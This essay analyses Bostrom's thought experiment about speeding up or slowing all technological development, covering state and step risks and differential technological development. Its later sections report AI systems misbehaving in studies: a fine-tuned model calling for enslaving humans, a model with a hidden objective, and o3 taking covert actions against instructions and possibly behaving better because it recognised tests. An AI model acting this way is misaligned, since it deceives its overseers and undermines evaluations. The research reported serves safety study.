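# Bostrom's macro-structural development accelerator: would faster or slower overall development lower existential risk?

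## Differential technological development, the framework around the thought experiment

The macro-structural development accelerator is an imaginary lever that changes how fast technology, politics and culture develop on the large scale, while everyday human life continues at its usual pace. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduces it on page 233 of *Superintelligence* (2014) and asks whether someone who found it should speed development up, slow it down or leave it alone. He asks because making people smarter would probably speed up many things at once, and he wants to know whether that would make the arrival of superintelligent machines safer or more dangerous.

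The lever appears in chapter 14, after several pages on the more practical question of whether anyone can, or should, change the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom's reasoning about it relies on those pages and on a few terms.

Bostrom evaluates technological development by its effect on existential risk. He counts as an existential disaster any event that would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and drastically reduce its potential (Bostrom, 2009). Permanent stagnation therefore qualifies, and his earlier paper, *Existential Risks* (2002), classes a failure to develop technological civilization as an existential disaster. On his terms, stopping development for good is not a safe option, so the remaining questions are how fast to develop technologies and in what order.

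A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise to that level from roughly human-level machine intelligence. Bostrom's "control problem" is how to make a superintelligence do what its makers intend. He expects humanity to get only one attempt at solving it, because an unfriendly superintelligence would stop people from replacing it or changing its preferences (preface, p. vii).

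On page 228, Bostrom distinguishes two perspectives for judging a policy. In the impersonal perspective, everyone counts equally, whenever they live, and creating new people has great value if their lives are worth living. In the person-affecting perspective, the only people who count are those who already exist or will exist regardless of the decision. If superintelligence arrives late, people alive now may not live to see it, so the person-affecting perspective gives more reason to hurry. From the impersonal perspective, a delay of some decades matters little if it makes survival more likely. Bostrom asks his question about the lever from the impersonal perspective.

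### Is steering technology futile?

Bostrom predicts (p. 229) that if a policymaker wants to cut funding for a field because it might eventually lead to something dangerous, researchers will protest. One of their arguments will be that the cut is pointless because if a technology is feasible, someone will build it anyway. He calls this the futility objection and notes that people almost never use it to argue against funding; scientists do not, for example, turn down grants on the grounds that a foreign laboratory would do the same work.

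Self-serving bias may explain the double standard, but Bostrom also offers a more respectable explanation. Suppose a technology brings a small benefit to the country that develops it but a larger harm to the world. If others would develop it anyway, the harm will occur regardless, so even a fairly altruistic country might as well take the benefit. Every country can reason this way, which explains why the objection is popular but doesn't make the result any better.

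For the sake of argument, Bostrom grants the objectors a strong premise, the technological completion conjecture: unless research and development effectively cease, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Even then, it does not follow that trying to steer technological development is futile. Research might cease, most obviously through an existential catastrophe. And even if every capability eventually arrives, funding decisions can change when it arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances, all of which matter.

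In *Differential Technology Development* (2024), Anders Sandberg illustrates the point about timing with two alternative histories that have the same inventions as ours in a different order. He sees no strong reason why people had to invent vaccines after long sea voyages began. If vaccines had come first, and the sailors had shared them, the New World would have avoided its massive pandemics. If space rockets had come before nuclear weapons, humanity might have had settlements off the planet by the time it could destroy itself.

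Bostrom's policy conclusion is the principle of differential technological development, which he first stated in section 9.4 of *Existential Risks*. He observed that bans get broken. Imperfect regulation may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but with self-replicating nanobots a single breach could end humanity. People can affect the rate of development and perhaps its sequence, so he recommended holding back dangerous technologies and bringing forward beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, this meant speeding up work on vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons.

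The 2014 form, on page 230 of *Superintelligence*, opens with "Retard the development of dangerous and harmful technologies" and keeps the same structure. It now gives priority to delaying dangerous technologies that raise existential risk and accelerating beneficial ones that lower it, including risk from nature.

Sandberg reviewed a long list of attempts to ban technologies and found that none was completely effective, though some did well. Bans tended to work where a technology needed large and visible infrastructure, where few people wanted it, or where a single body could decide on the ban and enforce it. A 1995 protocol prohibited blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them on a battlefield, and interest in them appears low. Bans on recreational drugs and strong encryption worked poorly.

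Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), thinks that Bostrom's 2002 paper dismisses bans too quickly. He compares bans to house locks, which are worth fitting even though they won't stop a determined burglar. He suggests that opposition to nuclear power stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology just by making them expensive to develop. This is compatible with the principle of differential technological development, since a ban that some people evade still delays the technology.

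### Preferred order of arrival

Some technologies raise certain existential risks and lower others, and superintelligence is the extreme case. On pages 230 and 231, Bostrom writes that it could deal with asteroids, supervolcanoes, natural pandemics and accidents with new technologies. If it led to a single decision-making power at the global level, it would also end wars, technology races and other coordination failures.

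Bostrom argues that it matters more for superintelligence to arrive before other dangerous technologies than for it to arrive soon. Natural risks are small over the relevant period, so the date hardly matters in itself. The order matters because superintelligence could reduce the risks of a technology such as advanced nanotechnology, which would build structures to atomic precision, while nanotechnology would do little about the risks of superintelligence.

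Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the transition to superintelligence carries a 30% risk of existential catastrophe and the transition to nanotechnology 10%. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it eliminates the risk from nanotechnology, so the total risk is 30%. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both transitions, and the total is 10% plus 30% of the remaining 90%, or 37%. The difference is n(1 − s), where s is the risk from superintelligence and n is the risk from nanotechnology. This is positive for any n above zero and any s below one, so it is safer to have superintelligence first even if it is by far the more dangerous technology. Bostrom accepts that there could therefore be a case for hastening the riskiest technology of all.

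But the calculation assumes the same 30% risk from superintelligence in both orders, and Bostrom says that "sooner-is-better" arguments depend on this assumption. If the extra years reduced that risk to 20%, developing nanotechnology first would give a total risk of 28% (10% plus 18%), and waiting would be safer. With these numbers, waiting is safer whenever the risk from superintelligence falls below about 22%. So the argument depends on how fast that risk falls compared with the danger humanity faces while it waits.

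Bostrom has "several quite strong reasons" for expecting the risk from superintelligence to fall significantly over several decades. A later arrival leaves more time to work on the control problem. Researchers had only recently recognized the problem when he wrote, and most of the best ideas were no more than about a decade old. He thought useful progress might continue for a century or more if the problem proved very hard. Favourable trends would also have more time to continue. Countries might cooperate more and fight less, more children might get proper food and schooling, and by the end of the century humanity would have another hundred years of mistakes to learn from.

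He admits that how much these trends matter depends on how optimistic one is. Some developments could do good or harm. Better surveillance and lie detection, for example, could help governments coordinate or help a totalitarian regime become permanent. The argument from research time is stronger because it assumes only that people keep working on the problem and that their work accumulates.

This is a shift from 2002. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom called early superintelligence desirable because humanity would have to face its dangers eventually anyway, and he did not suggest in section 9.4 that those dangers might shrink with time.

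If delaying AI lowers existential risk, it presumably does so only up to a point. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delay is worthwhile as long as another year of alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue the intended goals, removes more risk than that year adds through the chance that somebody builds another dangerous technology. Because research has diminishing returns, the added risk should eventually exceed the reduction, and the paper advises against a delay of hundreds or thousands of years.

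The argument's other weakness is its assumption that superintelligence would make nanotechnology safe. Bostrom argued in 2002 that superintelligence would speed up nanotechnology as a whole and so shorten the dangerous gap between the first destructive replicators and adequate defences. Nielsen finds this "not obvious at all". If superintelligence helps attackers more than defenders, it makes the situation worse. In the numerical example, n would then remain after superintelligence arrived, and the advantage of developing superintelligence first would shrink or vanish.

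Even someone who knows the best order in which to develop technologies may be unable to bring it about. Whole brain emulation, which copies a brain into software in enough detail to reproduce its workings, might be a safer route to machine intelligence than synthetic AI. But on page 237 Bostrom warns that the neuroscience it requires could first produce neuromorphic AI, which imitates some features of the cortex without being a proper emulation, and which he suspects is worse than synthetic AI. Funding emulation research could therefore lead to the worst of the three. Bostrom uses the term "technology coupling" for a predictable link like this, in which developing one technology tends to lead to another.

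### Which technologies count as protective?

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, reworked the principle for governments and research funders. They modelled it on climate policy, where support for low-emission energy reduced a harm without a ban on electricity. In a summary of the preprint, they divide the helpful technologies into three kinds. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does to a coal plant. Defensive technologies reduce the danger without changing the risky technology. Substitutes, such as solar power, provide similar benefits at less risk.

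Applying this framework requires foreseeing what a technology will do and being able to change its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible, even late in the spread of a harmful technology. On timing, co-author Sandberg points to solar panels, whose price per module has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative shipments. He also argues that speeding up protective technologies should be easier than slowing down dangerous ones, because holding back a dangerous technology requires every capable actor to abstain, while a protective one needs only a single willing funder.

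Foresight is the weaker requirement, and Nielsen doubts it most. He argues that it is often unclear which technologies are protective. Many analysts thought that Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield would make an American first strike more likely, even though a shield looks purely defensive. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with superintelligent machines, or might give companies and governments a way to influence their users' thinking. Even a vaccine can serve as a weapon if one side withholds it. In Nielsen's experience, well-informed people disagree about such cases, even though they tend to find the answer obvious.

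In 2002, Bostrom listed surveillance and superintelligence among the technologies he recommended for reducing a broad range of risks. Nielsen, however, expects surveillance to increase risk by default, and suspects that few people today would put work on superintelligence on such a list.

This worry dates back to at least 1955, when the mathematician John von Neumann wrote that any separation of useful from harmful subjects "would probably diffuse into nothing in a decade" (quoted in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, 2023).

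Sandberg gives the best available reply, though he concedes that predictions about a technology's effects often fail. Hiram Maxim said that his machine gun would make war impossible. Soviet military censors saw no reason to hold back Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, and American engineers translated it and used it for the stealth bomber. But such predictions can still succeed in recognizable conditions. They are easier when the danger lies in a defining feature of the technology, as with the energy of nuclear reactions, or when the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly enough for people to watch what it does. Encryption that can withstand quantum computers is one of his clear cases, because the threat is specific and the remedy acts on it directly.

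*Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), the later version of the Sandbrink paper, also helps here because it focuses on specific risks across a set of technologies. It is easier to judge whether a technology lowers one named risk than whether it is good for humanity. Nielsen also wants to keep the principle, but he asks for repeated, independent evaluation of whatever people fund in its name.

This reply is convincing for vaccines and encryption, but much less so for general-purpose technologies, whose effects Sandberg himself calls unpredictable. AI is one of these, and the principle is weakest for AI, the technology Bostrom most wants to apply it to. Sandberg still considers the application to AI very clear, which is to advance safety methods ahead of capabilities. But Nielsen is among those who argue that some safety research has plausibly sped up the arrival of superintelligence.

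Even with correct labels, defences might not keep up with weapons. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about letting advanced AI spread and relying on faster defences, because the defences would have to work in every domain where a weapon of mass destruction is possible, and some future weapons may be far easier to build than to stop.

All these disputes concern relative speed, such as that of vaccines compared with pathogens, or control methods compared with machine intelligence. The lever instead changes the speed of large-scale development as a whole, so nanotechnology, superintelligence and work on the control problem would all come sooner or all come later, in roughly the same order. The principle of differential technological development does not directly imply that such a change is good or bad. But everyday life keeps its old pace when the lever moves, so people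 live through more or fewer ordinary years between one major change and the next.

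## What the lever changes, and the argument from state risks and step risks

Before he introduces the lever on page 233, Bostrom considers the limiting case of a universal accelerator, which would speed up everything, including research, wars, ageing, asteroid orbits and clocks. If all of these ran twice as fast, every event would still have the same causes and effects, and nobody inside the world would notice. The change would be equivalent to choosing a different unit of time, so it could not change the chance of an existential catastrophe. An acceleration matters only if it changes the speed of some processes relative to others.

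The macro-structural development accelerator does this by definition, because it acts on "macro-structural features of the human condition" and not on "micro-level human affairs". Bostrom first imagines someone pulling the lever in the slow direction. Inventions become rarer, and important political and cultural changes happen less often and less abruptly. More generations live and die within each era, and a person sees little change in the basic structure of life between childhood and old age.

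Humanity has already lived with slow large-scale development for most of its existence. Bostrom writes that fifty thousand years ago, a thousand years might have passed without one significant invention or globally important political change. People were still born, quarrelled with their neighbours and died at a normal rate, and he suspects that an average day was more eventful than it is now.

### Which processes move with the lever?

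Bostrom does not list which processes the lever speeds up and which it leaves unchanged, and some are hard to classify. Asteroid impacts are neither a feature of the human condition nor a human affair, so his definition doesn't strictly cover them. But his argument requires the number of impacts per year to stay the same, because faster development wouldn't reduce humanity's exposure to them if they became proportionally more frequent.

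People also have to age at the usual rate in calendar time, since more generations pass within an era if the lever slows development. But medicine is a technology, and if acceleration brings forward a treatment that lets people live to 200, it changes the rate of births and deaths, which the lever is supposed to leave unchanged. The definition makes sense only if it rules out direct effects on everyday life and allows indirect ones.

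Generational turnover causes the opposite difficulty. Some political attitudes change because older people die and younger people replace them, so a large-scale change depends on an everyday process. If the lever doubles the speed of cultural change without doubling the death rate, people must be changing their minds faster.

Safety research is technological progress, so the lever should speed it up along with the rest of computer science. Researchers' days stay the same length, so each day has to produce more. Bostrom wants to use the lever to think about cognitive enhancement, which would have this effect because smarter researchers would get more done in a day.

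Institutions are the hardest case. A government can learn by analysis, which cleverer officials could do faster, but it also learns by living through elections, accidents and wars, and that experience accumulates at the pace of ordinary life. The lever therefore speeds up only some learning, and we can't tell from the definition alone how much of humanity's preparation for a dangerous technology it would speed up.

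### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom takes the impersonal perspective, so he judges the lever by its effect on existential risk. (He returned to timing in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), but considered it only for people who already exist, and left the impersonal analysis for future work that he said "might never get done".) His argument depends on distinguishing state risks from step risks.

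A state risk comes from being in a certain condition, and it accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. The longer a soldier keeps his head above the parapet, the more likely a sniper is to hit him. Most natural risks are state risks, including asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics. Some risks that people create are too. For example, as long as there is no authority above sovereign countries, each year brings some chance of a nuclear war that destroys civilization.

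A step risk comes from a necessary or desirable transition and disappears once the transition is complete. Its size usually doesn't depend in any simple way on how long the transition takes. In Bostrom's example, running across a minefield twice as fast does not halve the risk. He thinks the creation of superintelligence might be a step risk if the takeoff, the rise from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, is fast. The risk would then depend on what preparations people had made, and might not depend much on whether the takeoff lasted twenty milliseconds or twenty hours.

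On page 234 he makes three claims about the lever and draws a conclusion:

1. State risks favour acceleration, provided that humanity has a realistic prospect of reaching a later era in which the remaining existential risks are much lower.
2. If people knew that some step ahead was certain to destroy humanity, they should slow development down or even reverse it, so that more generations could live first. But Bostrom considers such certainty too pessimistic.
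3. State risk is currently low. If technology froze at its present level for a decade, an existential catastrophe in that time would be very unlikely, whereas ten more years before later technologies arrive might make their step risks significantly smaller.
4. Therefore the speed of development matters mainly because it affects how well prepared humanity is when it meets the key step risks.

The third claim depends on when the delay happens. Bostrom recommends delay only at the current stage, or at another time when state risk is low. Someone who could move the lever repeatedly might slow development in a safe period and speed it up in a dangerous one.

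The philosopher Toby Ord adopts the distinction in chapter 7 of *The Precipice* (2020), where he calls step risks "transition risks". The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *State vs. step risk* credits Bostrom with the distinction but notes that Nick Beckstead mentioned it earlier, in 2013. It adds that natural risks tend to be state risks and human-made risks step risks. Since Ord attributes most existential risk to human activity, the entry concludes that most of the danger comes from entering new states. That inference is rough, because nuclear war is a human-made state risk.

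Andy Fitch, who interviewed Ord about the book, said that people need to address state risks as fast as possible and manage transition risks as sustainably as possible. Ord replied with an image that doesn't fit neatly into either category. He compared humanity to someone walking along a narrow ledge, with a cliff on one side and a drop on the other. It would be good to get off the ledge soon, but it isn't obvious that running is the best way to do it.

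### The same argument in mathematical form

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) work out Bostrom's first claim in detail in *Existential Risk and Growth* and credit him with making it informally. In their simplest model, the annual risk of catastrophe, δ(A), depends only on the level of technology, A. Technology passes through level A at speed v(A), so humanity spends a time proportional to 1/v(A) at each level, and the cumulative risk X is the integral of δ(A)/v(A) over all levels. The probability of surviving forever is e^(−X).

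If development runs twice as fast at every level, X halves, even if the next technologies are more dangerous than the present ones. In that case the annual risk rises sooner, and people at the time may think the acceleration was a mistake. The exception is a path on which technology never becomes safe enough for X to be finite. Humanity is doomed on such a path, and a temporary acceleration makes no difference. Permanent stagnation is fatal in this model because the annual risk never falls to zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The annual risk might be lower than today's, but humanity would have to go through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one would presumably end in catastrophe.

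For step risks, they let the annual risk also depend on speed, in proportion to v raised to a power ζ (zeta). The risk at each level is then proportional to v^(ζ−1). When ζ equals 1, the speeds cancel out and the risk depends only on which steps are taken, as in Bostrom's minefield. Stopping before a dangerous step would reduce the risk, but changing when it is reached would not. If ζ is above 1, faster development increases risk, perhaps because simultaneous experiments are more dangerous than the same experiments done in sequence. If ζ is below 1, faster development reduces risk.

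The state-risk result holds only for a "perfectly balanced" acceleration, which brings forward everything that affects the risk by the same amount. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that an unbalanced acceleration can reduce humanity's chance of surviving forever to zero. Suppose the annual risk is A multiplied by a safety factor x, which falls as policies and tools improve over time, however fast technology moves. Let x fall as 1/(1 + t)², where t is time, and let A grow as (1 + t)^k. If k is 0.5, the total risk over all time, X, is 2 and humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving forever. If k is 1.5, X is infinite and the chance is zero.

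Bostrom's lever can produce this kind of imbalance. Natural risks don't matter here, but any protection that relies on lived experience does, because the lever doesn't change how fast people gain that experience. The simple model therefore supports his first claim but doesn't show that acceleration is safer overall.

### How much depends on low state risk

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dangerous transition lies 100 years away and carries a 10% step risk, that state risk is 0.1% a year until then, and that humanity is safe afterwards. Humanity then has about a 90.5% chance of reaching the transition and an 81.4% chance of both reaching and surviving it.

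Suppose someone pulls the lever and doubles the speed of development, so that the transition comes after 50 years. The chance of reaching it rises to 95.1%, but people have half as many ordinary years to prepare, so the step risk may be higher. The acceleration lowers total risk as long as the new step risk is below 1 − 0.9 × 0.999^50, or about 14.4%. If state risk is only 0.01% a year, the limit falls to about 10.4%, and even a slight loss of preparation makes the acceleration raise total risk.

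If halving the preparation time doubled the step risk to 20%, the faster path would be safer only if state risk exceeded about 0.24% a year. At a state risk of 0.01% a year, Bostrom's decade of delay would lower total risk if it cut the step risk from 10% to below about 9.9%.

Published estimates mostly support him. For natural risks, Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite a study that puts the annual rate below 1 in 870,000, so avoiding 50 years of exposure would reduce the risk by less than 0.006 percentage points. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* takes its other figures from Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe per century at 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and at about 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics. The paper's total state risk is about 0.003% a year, which puts the limit in the example at about 10.1%.

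Engineered pandemics could change this considerably. Ord estimates their risk at 1 in 30 per century, and the paper classes them as a step risk. That classification is doubtful, because once many people can make a dangerous pathogen, they can do so every year until adequate defences exist. Counting the whole 1 in 30 as state risk, spread evenly over the century, brings the total to roughly 0.037% a year and the limit to a little under 12%.

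*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* uses forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which provide a rough check. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and subject experts put it at 6%. Spread evenly over the period, these figures come to about 0.013% and 0.08% a year. They include AI and other step risks, so state risks alone must account for less. The superforecasters' estimates for extinction from pandemics are 0.01% or less for the whole period.

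All these numbers are judgments about events that have never happened, and the forecasts leave out permanent collapse without extinction. The direct figures also miss some of the risk that an anarchic world contributes. Ord told Fitch that ruling out war between great powers would remove perhaps a tenth of the existential risk over the coming century, partly because such wars make other dangers worse. Still, state risk alone would justify a large loss of preparation only if most of these estimates were far too low.

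### The Great Filter objection

In *Superintelligence 27* (2015), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace reported an argument by Kenzi Amodei. Amodei thought Bostrom was probably right that faster progress in computer hardware is undesirable, but she questioned one of his reasons, that the state risks of waiting for AI are low compared with the step risk from AI itself. Bostrom's third claim about the lever relies on much the same judgment.

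Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars, and nobody has seen a sign of a civilization around any of them. So at least one stage between the birth of a star and the colonization of space, called the Great Filter, must be extremely hard to pass. Humanity has nothing to fear from the filter if it lies behind us, perhaps at the origin of life, but will probably fail as everyone else did if it lies ahead. Some ways of reasoning about one's own existence favour a filter ahead, because more observers reach humanity's present stage if few civilizations perish before it.

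Amodei adds that the filter is probably not a superintelligence of the kind Bostrom fears, because a hostile machine that converted whole galaxies to its own purposes would be as visible as the civilization that built it. If humanity would be fairly safe after a successful superintelligence, the filter must come before AI. People should therefore worry more about everything else, including dangers nobody has thought of.

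Commenters in the reading group replied that an AI could destroy its makers and never leave the planet, so the empty sky doesn't rule out AI as the filter. They also suggested that a friendly superintelligence might choose to spread inconspicuously. Another commenter argued that the known risks, even taken together, look nowhere near deadly enough to stop almost every civilization. That makes a past filter more likely, and one participant proposed the emergence of cells as the hard stage.

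Amodei's argument is a reason to be less confident that state risk is low, but it gives little support for faster development. A future filter strong enough to explain why we see no other civilizations must stop nearly every civilization that reaches it. Those civilizations presumably developed at many different speeds, so it is hard to see why developing faster would help humanity escape. If the filter is a step that almost no civilization survives, Bostrom's second claim applies, and the best use of the lever is to slow development so that more generations live first.

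### Is AI a single step?

Bostrom's classification of superintelligence as a step risk depends on a fast takeoff. If AI improves over months or years while people use it everywhere, some of the danger comes from living alongside existing systems, and that part of the risk accumulates over time.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies this distinction in a model of a frontier AI company. State hazard comes from operating an AI system of a given capability and accrues every month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far capability advances, regardless of speed. Slower progress therefore adds months of state hazard without changing step hazard. During a pause, the company adds no step hazard but continues to accrue state hazard.

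The split between state and step hazard can matter a great deal. Gan uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which an 18-month takeoff at full speed carries a 75% risk of losing control of AI. As an illustration, if half of the cumulative hazard were state hazard and safety research achieved nothing in any extra time, taking twice as long would raise the risk to 87.5%, and taking half as long would lower it to about 65%. Gan's model does include safety research, which reduces both hazards for every later AI model, so a slower takeoff can still be safer if the research is productive enough.

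*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts decisive risks, in which a superintelligence causes an abrupt catastrophe, with accumulative ones. In accumulative risks, smaller harms that people usually regard as ethical or social problems may build up until they cross a critical threshold. This resembles a state risk because duration matters, but the danger in a given year also depends on how much damage people have repaired. Faster development would shorten the period of exposure, but it would also bring the harms closer together while much of the repair work continued at the old pace.

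The era after the transition may not be safe either. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a world run by transformative AI in which the annual risk of extinction rises with the logarithm of consumption, so exponential growth raises the risk by a constant amount each year. In another version of the model, the risk levels off at a maximum. An annual risk that never declines makes extinction certain eventually. Bostrom's argument that state risk is a reason to hurry depends on reaching a safer era, so it fails in such a world.

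### The order of technologies stays the same

The lever moves all technologies together, so one of the most prominent arguments for haste doesn't apply. Suppose nanotechnology is due in 40 years and superintelligence in 60. If development runs twice as fast, they arrive in 20 and 30 years, and humanity still has to survive nanotechnology without help from a superintelligence. Bostrom says in a note about computer hardware that an earlier superintelligence pre-empts the step risks of other technologies only if it arrives before they do.

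This greatly weakens the case for acceleration. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* calls step risks other than AI the strongest reason to bring superintelligence forward, and uses Ord's figures to put them at about 8% this century, close to his 10% for AI. State risk over the same century is about 0.3%. Hastening AI alone might avoid part of the 8%, but the lever speeds up development overall, so the same steps would still come in the same order.

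The gap between the steps does change, shrinking from 20 years to 10 in the example. This halves both humanity's exposure to any lasting danger from nanotechnology and the time it has to learn from the experience. Bostrom mentions in another note that an easier challenge might force humanity to build better institutions before it faces superintelligence. Those institutions would now have ten calendar years to develop instead of twenty.

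## Would faster development leave humanity better or worse prepared?

Bostrom introduces the accelerator to help judge cognitive enhancement, which covers any means, biological or not, of making individuals or groups think better. Enhancement would bring the intelligence explosion sooner, so humanity would have less time to prepare, but the people preparing would think better. Bostrom argues that whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the kind of preparation a danger requires (pp. 234–236).

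Bostrom's first example is a new weapon that people can see coming. Once it exists, every war would have a one-in-ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Humanity would have only about a 48% chance of surviving seven such wars (0.9^7), so it would be far better to give up war before the weapon arrives. Learning to do that is slow. The countries of the European Union now live in peace, but only after centuries of fighting one another. He imagines that the rest of the world might follow through gradual civilizing influences, or after a small nuclear war shocks people into building global institutions. If cleverer people would not learn to give up war much faster, enhancement would merely "burn the fuse faster" by bringing the weapon sooner.

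The control problem is different because it requires foresight and theory. Nobody can get direct experience of an intelligence explosion until it is too late, and there are few relevant historical precedents. Bostrom therefore suggests that two things may matter: (a) how much intellectual progress people have made on the control problem by the time of the explosion, and (b) how much skill and intelligence they have then to carry out the best solutions and improvise the rest. He suggests that the number of years before the explosion may not matter in itself. Enhancement obviously improves (b), but its effect on (a) is harder to work out.

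### More time, or the same work in less time?

Bostrom argues that a later superintelligence would be safer because researchers would have longer to work on the control problem. He also argues that accelerating development in general need not reduce the progress they make before superintelligence arrives, because their work would speed up too. These claims are compatible because the first is about delaying superintelligence without slowing work on the control problem.

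Suppose superintelligence is 40 years away at today's pace. If a policy delays only AI by ten years, safety researchers get 50 years of work done instead of 40. If the accelerator doubles the speed of all research, they have 20 years but work twice as fast, so they still get 40 years of work done. Halving the speed gives them 80 years at half the pace, and the total is again 40. In general, they complete 40 × s/c years of work before superintelligence arrives, where safety research runs at s times its current speed and AI development at c times its current speed.

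The lever does change how many years people live through, from 20 in the fast case to 80 in the slow one. So if Bostrom's decade of delay came from the lever, it would help only with preparation that proceeds at the pace of ordinary life, and would add nothing to purely theoretical work on the control problem.

Cognitive enhancement would leave (a) unchanged if it raised s and c equally. Bostrom gives two reasons to expect it to raise s more. The first is that progress on the control problem may depend especially on extreme intellectual ability. AI developers can make up for a lack of brilliance by running more experiments, but he thinks trial and error has only a limited role in solving the control problem. If AI were 40 years away, and enhancement made AI development 2 times as fast and safety research 2.5 times as fast, researchers would complete 50 years' worth of safety work in the 20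 years before AI arrived. They would complete the same amount without enhancement if AI were delayed by a decade.

His other reason is that it takes foresight to see why the control problem deserves priority, so more capable people and societies are more likely to work on it. He tentatively concludes that enhancement is desirable, at least with regard to the risks of an intelligence explosion.

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected enhancement to be harmful, largely because of an argument about economic growth discussed below. He also pointed out that smarter people are not necessarily more rational. This weakens Bostrom's second reason, since someone who is brilliant at building AI can still be poor at judging whether to build it.

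### Trial and error in alignment research

Bostrom's first reason has held up less well. Much recent alignment research consists of experiments on language models, and some of the results would have been hard to reach by theory. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. On a set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans.

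Researchers can also gain experience through rehearsal, without a catastrophe. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could query the model but could not inspect its weights or training data, failed.

But experiments may stop being informative once a model can detect that it is being tested. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 not to take covert actions against its instructions, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also reasoned more often about being tested, so some of the improvement may have come from recognizing the test. This is close to Bostrom's original worry that researchers can't practise on the decisive case.

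Bostrom's premise looks wrong for much of the work and plausible for the last step. That reduces the advantage he expected from enhancement, because safety researchers also have to wait for experiments. They need capable models to experiment on, so years gained early may help less than years gained late. By 2026 Bostrom expected safety work to go especially fast once developers had an advanced system to study.

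### Does AI assistance speed up safety work as much as capability work?

Bostrom says that most of his remarks about enhancement apply equally to non-biological means of making people more effective. AI research assistants are one such means, and there is now some evidence of how they affect the speed of AI development.

The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that Anthropic's models now improve at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they used to. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and tentatively attributes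 about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

Outsiders can't fully check this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

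If overall progress doubles, researchers must have sped up by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result. Capabilities depend on training compute and algorithms, so if compute grows at its old rate, algorithms must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of the labour speed-up, so labour must be 4 to 9 times as productive. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings her rough estimate to 10. Anthropic employees informally report about 12.

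Cotra compares this to a "time warp bubble" in which a researcher lives through ten days for each day outside. Bostrom's lever would have a similar effect on research, but Cotra's bubble covers only one company and leaves out the regulators and voters who have to respond to that company's work.

Under Cotra's formula, AI assistance should speed up alignment research more than capability research if alignment research needs fewer large experiments. A tenfold increase in labour productivity makes a field that depends equally on labour and experiments about 3.2 times as fast (√10), but makes a field of pure thought 10 times as fast. Bostrom's first reason is the same argument applied to enhanced humans.

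However, the assistants may be worse at safety research. METR's evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, which many alignment questions lack. A researcher can measure whether a training method is faster, but has no known correct answer to check against when judging whether a model is concealing its goals. Companies also choose how much of the extra labour to devote to safety. And if the assistants' own intentions are in doubt, people have to take time to check their safety work. The same doubt applies to factor (b), because some of the skill available at the critical moment would belong to systems that nobody yet knows how to trust.

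METR measured how fast capabilities are advancing, but there seems to be no comparable estimate for safety research. If c at Anthropic is about 2, safety research relevant to its models must also go about twice as fast to keep (a) where it would have been. Some well-placed people seem to think it is falling behind. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry in September to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano went further in November. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. These are judgments, but they are reasons not to assume that AI help will raise s as much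 as c.

### Economic growth as a real lever

Of the things governments try to influence, economic growth is the closest to Bostrom's accelerator. It speeds up technology in general but leaves the length of a childhood or a parliamentary term roughly unchanged.

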